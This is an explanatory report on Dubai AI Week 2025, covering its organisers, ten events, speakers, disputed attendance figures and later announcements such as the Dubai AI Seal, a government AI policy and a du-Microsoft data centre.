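# Dubai AI Week 2025: its events, announcements and results

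## What was Dubai AI Week, and who organised it?

Dubai AI Week was a series of conferences, competitions, exhibitions and school lessons on artificial intelligence, held across Dubai from 21 to 25 April 2025. Its patron was Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, Crown Prince of Dubai and Deputy Prime Minister of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Most events were at the Museum of the Future and at AREA 2071, in the Emirates Towers complex, while a two-day business festival took place at Madinat Jumeirah. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI), a government unit that promotes AI in public services, organised the week, and its parent body, the Dubai Future Foundation (DFF), oversaw the programme.

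Dubai AI Week consisted of ten events. Outside bodies ran five of them, and at least six had been held before, so much of the week was existing events brought under a shared calendar and brand. When Sheikh Hamdan ordered the week on 19 December 2024, Gulf News similarly described it as a consolidation of several conferences and exhibitions into one main event.

### The foundation and the centre

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, ruler of Dubai and Prime Minister of the UAE, launched DFF in April 2016 with a fund of AED 1 billion (about $272 million) to invest in innovation. The government called it an "independent research endowment foundation" in Dubai Protocol's *Mohammed bin Rashid adopts Dubai Future Agenda and launches Dubai Future Foundation* (2016), but its independence is limited because the ruler decides the board's membership by decree. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid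 issues decree to restructure the Board of Trustees* (2025) announced the most recent decree. Sheikh Hamdan chairs the board. Mohammad Al Gergawi, the UAE's Minister of Cabinet Affairs, is vice chairman and managing director, and Omar Al Olama is deputy managing director. Al Olama is also the UAE's minister of state for AI, and his federal department, the UAE AI Office, helped to run several of the week's events. Official statements describe DFF as working "in collaboration with" that office, although Al Olama holds a senior post in both.

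DCAI is newer and has a narrower remit. Sheikh Hamdan launched it on 8 June 2023 to help Dubai's government departments use AI. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the government's first targets for the centre as training 1,000 employees from more than 30 departments in generative AI, starting dozens of pilot projects and supporting more than 20 technology startups. DFF, the Dubai Electricity and Water Authority, the Dubai Media Council and the Dubai Digital Authority jointly supervised the centre at its launch. Within a year the government was describing it as part of DFF, and Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisers' guide for visitors to the week, calls it "an initiative of" the foundation.

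Official accounts of who ran the week differ slightly. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI Week to welcome industry leaders, experts and officials*, the agenda of 13 April 2025, names DCAI as the organiser and DFF as the overseer. Eight days later, the office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends launch of Dubai AI Week 2025* described the two as joint organisers, but its closing statement returned to the first wording. The difference matters little because DCAI is part of DFF. The more exact account is that DCAI organised the week as a whole, while DFF supervised it, announced the agenda and ran several individual events jointly with DCAI.

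Four "strategic partners" supported them: the electricity and water authority, the Dubai Digital Authority, the Dubai Chamber of Digital Economy and the UAE AI Office. Company partners included Meta, Google, Microsoft, IBM, OpenAI and Nvidia.

### The AI plan behind the week

The organisers said the week supported the Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence (DUB.AI), a plan launched by Sheikh Hamdan on 29 April 2024 to speed up the emirate's adoption of AI. The government plans to review the blueprint and add projects every year. The blueprint's economic goals come from an older programme, the Dubai Economic Agenda D33, and are to add AED 100 billion (about $27 billion) a year to the economy through digital projects and to raise productivity by 50 percent.

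The first phase was more concrete. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed launches Dubai Universal Blueprint for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives the government's list of five measures: a Chief AI Officer for every government body, an incubator for AI and Web3 (blockchain-based internet services) companies, a commercial licence for AI firms, land for data centres, and an "AI Week" in schools and universities. The last of these is the closest the blueprint comes to Dubai AI Week. It continued as the schools programme, one of the ten events, and the citywide week around it came later.

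A Chief AI Officer leads the use of AI inside one government body. DCAI was responsible for assessing candidates, and Sheikh Hamdan approved the first 22 in June 2024. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed appoints 22 Chief AI Officers across government entities* (2024) lists officers for the police, customs, the public prosecution, the health authority, the Roads and Transport Authority, the municipality, and smaller bodies such as the ambulance service. These officials were the natural audience for a week about AI in government. Two days after the announcement, they met Sheikh Hamdan at the AI Retreat, the first event under the blueprint.

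### Older events under a new name

That first AI Retreat took place on 11 June 2024, mostly at the Museum of the Future, and was run by DCAI with the National Program for Artificial Intelligence. *Hamdan bin Mohammed announces that AI Retreat will become annual fixture* (Dubai Media Office, 2024) put attendance at over 2,500. Sheikh Hamdan set the next retreat for 29 April 2025, the first anniversary of DUB.AI's launch, but it was moved to 21 April for AI Week. The 2024 retreat had taken registrations through a public website, and Microsoft, Google, IBM and others gave workshops at AREA 2071 alongside the official roundtables. In December 2024 the organisers were still planning for more than 1,000 people in 2025. By April the retreat had become a closed meeting for about a hundred, and company sessions had moved to a separate event, the Dubai Assembly for AI.

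The Assembly's subject changed from the metaverse to generative AI and then to AI in general in under three years. DFF held a two-day Dubai Assembly for Generative AI in October 2023. Dubai Future Foundation's *Dubai Assembly for Generative AI* (2023) presented it as the successor to the previous year's Dubai Metaverse Assembly. A later summary from the foundation, under the same title (2025), lists more than 2,200 participants and over 70 speakers.

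The Global Prompt Engineering Championship was held for the second time. Prompt engineering means writing precise instructions to get the result one wants from an AI tool. DCAI held the first championship at AREA 2071 over two days in May 2024, with AED 1 million (about $272,000) in prizes for coding, literature and art. According to Dubai Protocol, Ajay Cyril and Aditya Nair of India won in coding and literature, and Megan Fowkes of Austria won in art. For 2025 the organisers kept the prize money at AED 1 million, dropped literature, and added video and gaming.

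Two of the larger events originated outside DFF. The Dubai AI Festival began in September 2024 as the Dubai AI & Web3 Festival. Dubai AI Campus, a cluster of AI companies in the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC), organised it with backing from DIFC, the emirate's financial free zone. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI & Web3 Festival Attracts 6,800 Visitors from over 100 Countries* reported more than 6,800 delegates and over 100 exhibitors, and gave November 2025 as the date of the second edition. Joining the week therefore brought the festival forward by about seven months, and the festival also dropped "Web3" from its name.

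Machines Can See, a summit on computer vision and machine learning, has the longest history of these events, and the one least connected with Dubai. Its organiser, the private company Polynome Events, billed the 2025 summit as the third edition, but that counts only the Dubai editions. The first summit of that name took place in Russia on 9 June 2017. HSE University's *Machines Can See* lists three organisers: the investment firm Sistema VC, the face-recognition company VisionLabs and the Strelka Institute. A Moscow edition followed in June 2018, and Biometric Update's *Machines Can See* places the "fifth annual" summit in Moscow in July 2021, with VisionLabs as host. Alexander Khanin connects the two series. In 2021 MTS AI, the Russian company he then headed, named him as the summit's founder, and in 2023 he brought it to the Museum of the Future as founder of Polynome. That first Dubai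 summit lasted one day. The second, on 17 April 2024, drew over 4,500 people, including online viewers, according to Middle East News 247's *4500 Experts and Enthusiasts Converge in Dubai for the Machines Can See* (2024).

These five and a programme for schools made up the December 2024 plan. Other events joined in the following months. One was the eighth International Conference on Education Quality, which Dubai's immigration authority, the General Directorate of Residency and Foreigners Affairs (GDRFA), runs with the Emirates Academy for Identity and Citizenship. Its 2025 theme was AI, and some programmes list it as the "AI Innovations Conference", so it is easy to count twice. Another was the Healthcare Information and Management Systems Society (HIMSS) summit for hospital and health-ministry executives. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI Week Expands Agenda with Global Events* quotes the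 society's regional director calling it a "partner event" of the week.

Middle East AI News' *Dubai AI Week to bring AI ecosystem together in April 2025* offers a commercial reason for established events to give up their own dates. The UAE hosts dozens of AI conferences and exhibitions a year, which makes it harder for organisers to compete for business and for delegates to choose between events. Sharing one week with a royal patron could help both. This is a trade newsletter's interpretation, not a stated policy, but it is consistent with the participating events keeping their own organisers and the festival selling its own tickets.

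### The ten events

The official agenda of 13 April listed nine events, while the opening-day statement gave a total of ten but named only nine. The missing event is a forum on AI in healthcare that the Dubai Health Authority held for invited guests on 22 April, which Middle East AI News included in its full list. The government's closing statement, Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed directs Dubai AI Week to return in April 2026* (2025), also includes an "AI in Healthcare Forum", separate from the HIMSS summit. It gives no date or organiser, but this is almost certainly the same event, and including it brings the number of events described in the closing statement to ten.

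The access terms below come from the organisers' visitor guide and their programme page, the Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Dubai AI Week 2025*. The terms for the health authority's forum come instead from Middle East AI News.

| Event | Organiser | Date (April 2025) | Venue | Who could attend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Retreat | DCAI and DFF, with the National Program for Artificial Intelligence | 21 | Museum of the Future | Invited guests |
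| Dubai Assembly for AI | DCAI and DFF | 21–25 | AREA 2071, Emirates Towers | Public, free with registration |
| AI Week in Schools | DCAI and DFF, with the Knowledge and Human Development Authority, Dubai's regulator of private schools | 21–25 | Schools across Dubai | Pupils and teachers, through their schools |
| Dubai Health Authority AI Forum | Dubai Health Authority | 22 | Government Accelerators, Emirates Towers | Invited guests |
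| Global Prompt Engineering Championship | DCAI and DFF | 22–23 | AREA 2071, Emirates Towers | Public; 24 finalists competed |
| International Conference on Education Quality (AI Innovations Conference) | GDRFA, with the Emirates Academy for Identity and Citizenship | 22–24 | Grand Hyatt Dubai and GDRFA headquarters | Invited guests |
| Dubai AI Festival | Dubai AI Campus, with DIFC and the UAE AI Office | 23–24 | Madinat Jumeirah | Ticket holders |
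| Machines Can See | Polynome Events, with the UAE AI Office and DFF | 23–24 | Museum of the Future and AREA 2071 | Public, free; sign-up for some sessions |
| HIMSS Executive Summit | HIMSS, with support from the Dubai Health Authority and Emirates Health Services | 23 | Emirates Towers Hotel | Invited guests |
| Dubai AI Week Hackathon: Agentic AI | DCAI and DFF, with the company Hackmasters | 25 | AREA 2071 and Dubai Future Accelerators | Competitors; no access label on the programme |

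Four of the ten events were invitation-only, and a fifth admitted only schools. Each event kept its own registration, so adding up their lists to get the week's attendance could count the same person more than once.

### What the organisers said it was for

Most of the aims officials gave beforehand were too broad to test. In the original order, Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed issues directives for organising the Dubai AI Week initiative*, Sheikh Hamdan spoke of gathering experts to find solutions that benefit humanity, create opportunities and establish good practice in using AI. The April agenda added international collaboration, better government services and economic growth, and Al Gergawi spoke of turning the technology's potential into practical results. Officials gave no baseline or deadline for any of these aims.

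The programme page lists eight themes: governance and policy, sustainability, education, healthcare, economic growth, finance, gaming and entertainment, and the future of work. Seven are about using AI or living with the results, while the governance theme combines fairness, security and trust with rules that "drive innovation". The week was for people who had already decided to adopt AI. Safety was also discussed, notably at Machines Can See, whose theme was "Good AI: Making the World a Safer Place", but it was not the main focus.

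Most of the figures the organisers committed to described the event's size. Alomar (2024), in *Sheikh Hamdan bin Mohammed announces Dubai AI Week for 2025*, reported an expected attendance of more than 10,000. The agenda four months later repeated that figure and added over 180 speakers, more than 150 sessions and workshops, over 25 technology companies and more than 15 country delegations. One target concerned output, with the AI Retreat due to launch ten strategic AI initiatives.

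On the eve of the opening, Sheikh Hamdan promised that Dubai would begin to assess government bodies on how far they had integrated AI, and universities on their contribution to AI research and teaching, according to Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed* (2025). "Those who do not embrace AI today will fall behind," he added. The assessments would cover the departments that had newly appointed Chief AI Officers.

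## What happened at the main events, and who took part?

### The AI Retreat

The AI Retreat opened the week on 21 April at the Museum of the Future, with more than 150 invited officials and experts. Omar Al Olama, the AI minister, gave the opening keynote, on the next five to ten years. The programme Dubai Media Office published the day before also listed keynotes by Michael Spranger, chief operating officer of Sony AI, and Yossi Matias, head of Google Research. The retreat centred on four closed roundtables, which covered data and governance, digital infrastructure, economy and investment, and talent development. Sheikh Hamdan attended all four.

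The organisers published very little about what participants said at the AI Retreat. Dubai Media Office reported only that they discussed policies and legislation, looked at opportunities for using AI and outlined ways to increase its benefits. The invitation page, Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *Join Us at the AI Retreat* (2025), advertised twelve "scenario discussions", proposals for AI legislation and work on policies for responsible development. The official account of the day does not mention any proposals.

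### The Dubai Assembly for AI

The Assembly was the public part of the week, with five days of short talks, workshops and product demonstrations at AREA 2071. Sheikh Hamdan toured it on the first day. Dubai Protocol's *Hamdan bin Mohammed attends ‘Dubai Assembly for AI’ during Dubai AI Week* (2025) mentions exhibits by Meta and Teslasuit, which makes full-body virtual reality suits, and projects from 60 startups. Twenty universities and research institutions also took part.

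Much of the programme was practical, and some of it was close to a sales pitch. Google demonstrated its coding assistant, IBM gave a presentation on saving $2 billion through AI, and X ran workshops on its chatbot, Grok. Dubai's electricity and water authority described its use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Chief AI Officers of Dubai Customs and the Roads and Transport Authority joined Mario Nobile, head of Italy's digital agency, on a panel about early findings from a study of Chief AI Officers by IBM and the Dubai Future Foundation.

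Another panel asked company founders why they had chosen Dubai. Sachin Dev Duggal, founder of the app-building company Builder.ai, cited demand across the Gulf and the market's stability. LatestLY (2025), carrying a report from the state news agency WAM, also quotes him praising a leadership "incredibly open to building AI-powered platforms" and laws that reflected this, though he had little reason to be critical on the organisers' stage.

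The organisers counted 25 international delegations. The published programme lists sessions for ten countries: South Korea, the United States, Italy, Estonia, India, South Africa, Germany, Nigeria, Australia and the United Kingdom. Canada also sent a delegation, and another session covered Latin America. Not all the sessions represented national governments. The German one belonged to ARIC, an AI centre in Hamburg, and the Australian one presented the view from New South Wales.

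Sponsorship of the week and a place on its stages were different things, although many companies had both. The technology partners were Meta, IBM, Google, Microsoft, Yango, Gartner, Swift, PwC, OpenAI, Nvidia, Palantir, Cohere and ElevenLabs. The opening-day programme on the Dubai AI Week (2025) website names speakers from six of them:

- Gartner: Joe Youssef Malek, a vice president for executive programmes
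- Microsoft: Shereen Chalak Maalouf, finance chief of its UAE business, and Mostafa Sallam, a human resources leader
- Google: Tiago Henriques, head of AI and machine learning in the UAE
- Meta: Jordan Fieulleteau, who works on policy for its Reality Labs division
- IBM: Anthony Marshall, a research director
- Yango: Sergej Loiter, head of its search, AI and advertising technology business

Nvidia, Cohere and OpenAI also had sessions, without named speakers. OpenAI's two sessions were informal interviews titled "What Have You Been Up To These Days?" The Assembly's programme lists no session or speaker for Palantir, Swift, PwC or ElevenLabs. Some sessions have no speakers listed, so staff from those companies may still have taken part.

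### The Dubai AI Festival

The Dubai AI Festival, whose theme was "Enabling Digital Economies", was the most commercial of the large events. Entry to the exhibition cost $99, a conference pass $799 and a VIP pass $1,599, according to *Dubai AI Festival 2025* (2025), a listing by WAIFC, an alliance of international financial centres.

The Dubai AI Festival's speakers were also more senior than most of those at the Assembly. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed visits the Dubai AI Festival* names Werner Vogels, chief technology officer of Amazon; Xu Li, chief executive of the Chinese AI company SenseTime; Nigel Toon, head of the British chip designer Graphcore; Anirudh Devgan, head of the chip-design software company Cadence; and Bhavish Aggarwal, founder of the Indian company Ola. The first day's panels covered finance, healthcare, transport and space exploration. The exhibition had a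 pavilion of Chinese startups, presented through the Sino-International Entrepreneurs Federation, and another of South Korean startups.

### Machines Can See

Machines Can See, held on the same two days as the festival, combined a research conference with a startup fair and a meeting of ministers. Michael Bronstein of Oxford University spoke about geometric deep learning, which builds the shape and symmetry of objects such as molecules into a neural network, and its use in drug discovery. Marc Pollefeys of ETH Zurich and Microsoft demonstrated fast 3D mapping for robots and augmented-reality glasses. Gerard Medioni of Amazon Prime Video showed models that use the content of individual scenes to recommend programmes.

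The ministerial session, "Wanted: AI to Retain and Attract Talent to the Country", was about the competition for skilled people. Al Olama took part for the UAE, alongside four ministers from abroad. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid bin Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends opening* (2025) gives their main points:

- Amr Talaat of Egypt presented the second phase of his country's AI strategy, with specialised training and more data centres.
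- Gobind Singh Deo of Malaysia stressed computing power and a supply of new startups.
- Zhaslan Madiyev of Kazakhstan promoted a visa for remote workers and a new national AI centre.
- Meutya Hafid of Indonesia announced a national laboratory of GPUs, the chips used for AI, and short courses for 50,000 developers a year.

The ministers agreed to write a joint paper on moving talent across borders and to try sharing data in healthcare and city services. The same account says they agreed on "three imperatives" but lists only two: faster visas and building ethics into AI systems from the start. Their interests competed, since an engineer who moves to Dubai on a fast visa may be one that Egypt or Kazakhstan wanted to keep.

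The summit had its own sponsors, which included Digital Dubai, Dubai Police, Emirates, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, IBM, SAP, Huawei and the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, according to an article by the organiser, Polynome, in Tech Wire Asia (2025). Amazon Web Services, Nvidia and SAP each ran a workshop. IBM and the university had speakers on the main stage, while Dubai Police gave sessions on DNA analysis and, behind closed doors, predictive policing. Polynome named no speaker from Huawei. It also reported that more than 300 startups pitched to investors, including the venture capital firms EQT Ventures and Balderton and the Abu Dhabi state investor Mubadala.

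### Competitions, schools and specialist conferences

Nearly 3,800 people from 125 countries entered the Global Prompt Engineering Championship, and 24 of them competed in Dubai for the AED 1 million prize fund. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence said there were twelve judges, but their scoring criteria are less clear. The event website refers to "speed, quality, and accuracy", but that text is left over from the 2024 championship and still gives that year's dates and categories. The winners were Abdulrahman Al Marzooqi in coding, Yahya Kaddoura in art, Ibrahim Helmy in gaming and Ibrahim Hajjo in video.

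At the hackathon on 25 April, 170 participants had a morning to build AI agents for practical problems. The schools programme introduced more than 10,000 pupils from 60 schools to basic ideas about AI.

More than 500 people from 31 government bodies attended the Dubai immigration authority's conference on education quality. The authority had planned for more than 200 research papers. The HIMSS summit for health executives covered generative AI, genomics and precision medicine. The Dubai Health Authority's forum had the theme "Enhancing Healthcare with AI". That morning's programme at the forum's venue included panels on protecting patient data, emergency response and moving from trial projects to everyday use.

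### What speakers said about safety and regulation

Al Olama made the week's best-known remark on regulation in his Retreat keynote. He argued that conversations about AI everywhere focus on innovation and regulation, but that the UAE had adopted a third idea, "acceleration", as its ethos. Aletihad's *AI Retreat opens in Dubai* (2025) reports that he qualified this by saying "we should not compromise regulation for the sake of innovation". The aim, he said, should be to speed up the use of AI in the best way possible. Economy Middle East's *Dubai AI Week* reports that he also called for AI that is "frictionless" and for every new company in the country to be "AI-first". Dubai AI Week's own summary, *Outcomes of the Week* (2025), reprints the remark about acceleration without the qualification.

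Two days later Al Olama spoke at the opening of Machines Can See, whose theme was "Good AI: Making the World a Safer Place". He talked of "responsible AI" and of making the UAE the easiest place on Earth for leading researchers to live and work. Much of the summit treated safety as something AI provides, for example through better policing. The National's *Global AI leaders to gather at Machines Can See Summit* previewed a panel on safe cities with Dubai Police. On this view of safety, faster adoption makes people safer. It can do harm, though, where the AI itself is unreliable, open to attack or unfair.

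Some speakers did address those problems. Paolo Benanti, who teaches AI ethics at the Pontifical Gregorian University in Rome, joined a panel on balancing scale and safety. Rob van der Veer of the Software Improvement Group, a company that assesses software quality, gave a keynote on five steps to reduce the risks of AI models. On the second day he led a live demonstration of attack and defence during a panel on adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs designed to make an AI system fail. According to Polynome, speakers on these panels called for continuous audits, transparent supply chains and "red-teaming", in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Sheikh Nahyan bin Mubarak, the UAE's minister of tolerance, argued that "AI without human values is a compass with no direction", as TahawulTech's *Second Day of ‘Machines Can See 2025’ showcases Spatial AI, Robotics* (2025)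 reported.

Safety and ethics took up a small part of the Assembly's programme. Dubai AI Week's *Agenda* (2025) and the separate daily listings contain nearly 200 sessions, about a dozen of which have titles that refer to AI ethics, safety, privacy or security, or to AI's risks in a particular field. The first day included a 25-minute panel called "AI Safety in Action: From Theory to Practice" and others on ethics, rights and responsible design. The Dubai AI Week (2025) listing for 22 April includes talks called "AI Security Assessor" and "To Protect the AI Era We Need to Secure the AI". A session on "ethically aware AI" ran on both 23 and 24 April, and a panel on the 23rd covered sandboxes, which are supervised settings for testing new technology.

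None of the titles mentions risks from more advanced AI, such as systems that act against their operators' wishes or help people build weapons. A speaker could still have raised these subjects under a broader title, and the listing for "AI Safety in Action" gives no description or speakers. But of the 19 quotations the organisers chose as highlights for their outcomes document, none is about advanced AI getting out of control, and one, from Nabil Hachem of IBM Consulting, is about the security of AI systems.

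### How many people attended?

The organisers forecast over 10,000 participants and 180 speakers. Afterwards they reported over 30,000 participants and 700 speakers. They also raised the number of sessions from 150 to 250 and the number of country delegations from 15 to 25.

The new total of 30,000 includes 10,000 school pupils and students, according to the outcomes document. Dubai Media Office's closing statement misleadingly described the 30,000 as "experts and participants from more than 100 countries", though a third were local schoolchildren. Without them, the total is about 20,000, twice the forecast.

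The attendance forecast was also too low for the organisers' own plans. In the April agenda, Dubai Media Office expected 2,500 people at the Assembly and 8,000 at the festival, a total of 10,500 before counting any other event. The speaker forecast had the same problem, because the festival and Machines Can See had about 100 speakers each. The 700 speakers reported later average fewer than three per session, which is believable for a programme with many panels.

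| Event | Forecast in the April agenda | Reported afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Dubai Assembly for AI | over 2,500 | over 10,000 |
| Dubai AI Festival | 8,000 | over 10,000 |
| AI Week in Schools | none | over 10,000 |
| Global Prompt Engineering Championship | 24 finalists from 3,800 applicants | nearly 3,800 |
| Machines Can See | none | over 3,500 |
| International Conference on Education Quality | none | over 500 |
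| Hackathon | none | 170 |
| AI Retreat | over 100 | over 150 |
| Total | over 10,000 for the week | about 38,100 by addition; over 30,000 in the official total |

The figures for individual events add up to about 8,100 more than the official total, even though the closing statement gives no attendance for the two health events. Part of the gap comes from the championship, whose 3,800 "participants" were entrants, only 24 of whom reached the final in Dubai. Counting only those 24 brings the sum down to about 34,300.

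People who went to more than one event could account for the remaining 4,300. The Assembly, the championship final and part of Machines Can See shared the same complex, so an overlap of that size is plausible. But this is only a reconstruction, because neither the closing statement nor the outcomes document explains how the organisers counted, or whether someone who visited the Assembly on three days counted once or three times. The forecast and the result differ most for the Assembly. The organisers had expected 2,500 "leaders, policymakers, and executives" and later reported 10,000 "participants and visitors", a much wider category.

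At least one of the large attendance figures was not a final count. Dubai Media Office reported that the festival had "attracted over 10,000 industry experts" on its opening day, while still inviting readers to register for the second day. The closing statement gives the same number. On 21 April, the first day of AI Week, WAM also reported forecast figures as actual attendance, saying that more than 10,000 people from over 100 countries had taken part.

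The figures for Machines Can See also changed. Dubai Media Office reported more than 2,000 attendees on the first day, and Polynome reported 3,500 at the close. Arrivals on the second day could explain the difference. In April 2025, Polynome reported delegates from 45 countries, but in a later press release on Zawya it gave the same attendance and raised the number of countries to 82 without explanation. Counting nationalities instead of countries of residence, or including people who watched online, could account for the increase. Polynome also reported 4.7 million online views over the two days, but one person can generate many views.

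## What was announced, and what has come of it?

At the end of the week, Dubai Media Office counted more than 30 new initiatives, partnerships and agreements. The outcomes document lists 27 at most, counting the championship's prize-giving, an upgraded robot at the Museum of the Future and a mortgage chatbot from the property company Huspy. The document does not link any of them to the AI Retreat, which was due to launch ten.

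Several of the smaller announcements were agreements to cooperate. Dubai's public housing agency signed a memorandum of understanding with the AI company Beyond Limits, the health authority signed one with ESCP Business School on training health managers, and DFF signed one with the University of Birmingham Dubai. Such memoranda usually record an intention without creating an enforceable duty. DFF also renewed a startup programme with the investment firm Antler. The programme had received 10,000 applications that year, up from 2,000 the year before, but they came in before the renewal and so were not a result of the week.

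### The AI policy and the promised evaluations

Dubai's AI Policy for Government Entities, which covers every department of the Dubai government, is the closest thing to a binding rule among the announcements. Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed reviews first edition of Dubai State of AI Report* (2025) traces the policy to commitments made at the 2024 AI Retreat and lists its four principles: explainability, human-centricity, interoperability and proactive regulation. Explainability means people can find out how a system reached its result, and interoperability means different departments' systems can work together.

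The launch statement sets no specific duties based on these principles. It mentions no prohibited uses, approval process, deadline or penalty, and it does not say who would check that departments comply. The policy is an instruction within government, so it would affect private companies mainly as suppliers.

There are signs that officials are putting the policy into practice. In April 2026 Digital Dubai, the emirate's digital authority, started an AI training programme for all government employees. According to Dubai Media Office's *Digital Dubai launches AI to build an AI ready government workforce*, one part of it teaches Chief AI Officers how to implement the policy. The same month Digital Dubai published a framework that sorts government AI systems into four groups, based on whether a system serves staff or the public and whether it is an agent or a retrieval system, which answers questions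 from a set of documents. Middle East AI News' *Digital Dubai introduces AI Integration Matrix for AI adoption* reported that the framework was already guiding more than 100 deployments. The framework is meant to help departments choose investments and avoid duplicating work, not to check whether a system is explainable or fair.

Sheikh Hamdan's promise to evaluate government bodies on their integration of AI is less developed, as he gave no scoring method, assessor or date. His full statement, at the front of Dubai AI Week's outcomes document, says the evaluation will cover both operations and "team capabilities". Departments still had good reason to take the promise seriously, because he also chairs Dubai's Executive Council.

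A score for integration could reward departments for using more AI, whether or not it helps. Some of the officials concerned had already warned against that. Shaer, Subramani and Salem, in *Generative AI Adoption amongst Dubai Government Employees*, interviewed the Chief AI Officers of five departments that were ahead in using generative AI, including Dubai Police, Dubai Customs and the electricity and water authority. The officers said that careful planning mattered more than adoption, that a badly chosen use could do more harm than good, and that older kinds of AI were often a better fit. They wanted departments to measure risks, service quality and staff satisfaction as well as savings. They also thought departments should now cooperate instead of competing, because the technology takes so much money and expertise. An evaluation that ranked departments against each other would encourage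 them to compete.

### The Dubai AI Seal

The Dubai AI Seal began as a voluntary certificate and has since become close to a condition for selling AI to the Dubai government. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence's *15 AI Use Cases in Government* dates its launch to January 2025, before AI Week. The first companies to receive it were celebrated during the week in April.

Companies apply for the Dubai AI Seal online, free of charge. The Dubai Centre for Artificial Intelligence (DCAI) checks that they provide AI services in Dubai and places them in one of six tiers, from E (lowest) through D, C, B and A to S (highest). According to DCAI's *Dubai AI Seal* (2025), the tiers measure a company's contribution to Dubai's AI economy. DCAI assesses what the company does, how many AI specialists it employs, its current and future projects, and its partnerships with government and business. It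 also lists data security among its criteria, but a Tier S seal mainly reflects economic contribution and does not mean that a company's products are safer or more accurate than those of a Tier C company.

Large companies do well on such criteria. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai AI Seal sets industry standard for trusted AI* lists e&, the Emirati telecommunications group, and IBM, a partner of the week, among the first to reach Tier S. *UAE goes AI* (Varghese, 2025) reports that 325 companies had applied for the seal by 15 May 2025.

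A seal gives its holder a serial number that customers can check, the right to display the certificate, and access to government-led AI projects. That access became more valuable in October 2025, when Dubai's Department of Finance urged government bodies to give AI service and consultancy contracts only to seal holders. It is unclear how binding this is, because Dubai Media Office's *Dubai Finance Calls on Government Entities to Contract AI-Certified Suppliers* variously calls it urging, an instruction, a directive and a requirement. The department cited Article 15 of a 2020 law on government contracts, but by the department's own account that article requires only that suppliers hold a UAE licence and have authority to provide the goods or services. The seal is open only to companies licensed in Dubai, so a government body that hired only seal holders would have to turn away a supplier licensed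 only in Abu Dhabi, even though the law as described would allow it to hire that supplier.

In The National's *Dubai Finance Department urges government agencies to use companies with AI seals* (2025), Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, supported the seal as an attempt to bring order to a market full of exaggerated claims, but warned that certification could become "a box-ticking exercise". A government buyer can use the seal to rule out companies that only pretend to use AI, but still has to test whether a product works.

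### Transport, the data centre and education

The Roads and Transport Authority's AI Strategy 2030 is a plan for 81 projects. RTA's *Launching AI Strategy 2030 Featuring 81 Projects and Initiatives* (2025) divides them among six areas: public happiness, mobility, traffic management, licensing, the authority's own organisation and the upkeep of its assets. The main targets, as reported by Economy Middle East, are to cut travel times by 20 to 30 percent, through better traffic signals and changes for pedestrians, and to raise productivity by 25 to 40 percent. The outcomes document gives only the upper figures, "up to 30%" for travel time and 40 percent for productivity. It does not specify which journeys or which year the authority will use as a baseline.

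The number of projects is a poor measure of the plan's ambition. Dubai Media Office's *RTA updates 5-year Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reported 140 planned projects in an earlier version of the plan. According to Dubai Media Office (2025), the authority exhibited AI projects at GITEX, a technology trade fair, in October 2025 and described them as part of a move towards services that can predict needs and make decisions. Judging whether the projects are working would require measured journey times, which an exhibition cannot provide.

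The largest sum announced during the week was AED 2 billion (about $544 million) for a hyperscale data centre, a very large centre that typically has thousands of servers. Under a commercial deal, du, a UAE telecommunications company, is to build and run the centre, and Microsoft is to be its main tenant, using it for cloud computing. According to Dubai Media Office's *Hamdan bin Mohammed witnesses announcement of AED2 billion hyperscale data centre* (2025), du will build it in phases as demand grows.

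The AED 2 billion covers both building and operating costs, according to MEED's *Du and Microsoft sign $544m hyperscale deal*, so the construction budget must be smaller. The project is large for du but not exceptional, since the company already ran five data centres in the UAE and had revenue of AED 12.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about six times the project's cost, according to The Datatech Times' *du posts 6.2% nine-month revenue rise as licence renewed for 20 years* (2026). Neither company appears to have announced a completed phase by late 2026. Du and Microsoft announced the deal during Dubai AI Week, but they must have negotiated the terms before April 2025, so the event probably did not cause it.

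Two other announcements concerned education. Dubai AI Campus and DIFC launched the Dubai AI Academy, which is meant to spread AI skills across the main sectors of the economy. The University of Birmingham Dubai announced what the organisers call the emirate's first PhD programme in AI. Both are new services, so they are firmer commitments than the memorandum that DFF and the university signed alongside them. But neither the closing statement nor the outcomes document gives a number of places, a start date or a target for graduates, so there was no stated goal to judge either one by.

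### The economic forecasts

Digital Dubai and DFF published the first Dubai State of AI Report during the week. It examined more than 100 uses of AI in government, some running and others still in development. According to the report, AI could add a cumulative AED 235 billion (about $64 billion) to the economy by 2030.

The launch statement, carried in Zawya's *Digital Dubai and Dubai Future Foundation launch inaugural Dubai State of AI*, attributes this forecast to "internal estimates and proportional economic modelling" without further explanation. The phrase may mean that analysts took a larger forecast, for the UAE or the world, and assigned Dubai a share of it. The statement gives no starting year, range or account of what would happen without AI. According to the statement, many of the systems already produce measurable results, but it includes no measurements.

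AED 235 billion would be a very large effect for Dubai's economy, and only one sentence explains how the figure was calculated. Dubai Media Office's *Dubai’s GDP surges 4.7% to reach AED 122 billion in Q2 2025* put output for the first half of 2025 at AED 241 billion, or about AED 482 billion a year. Spread evenly over five or six years, AED 235 billion would be AED 39 to 47 billion a year, or 8 to 10 percent of output at the 2025 level.

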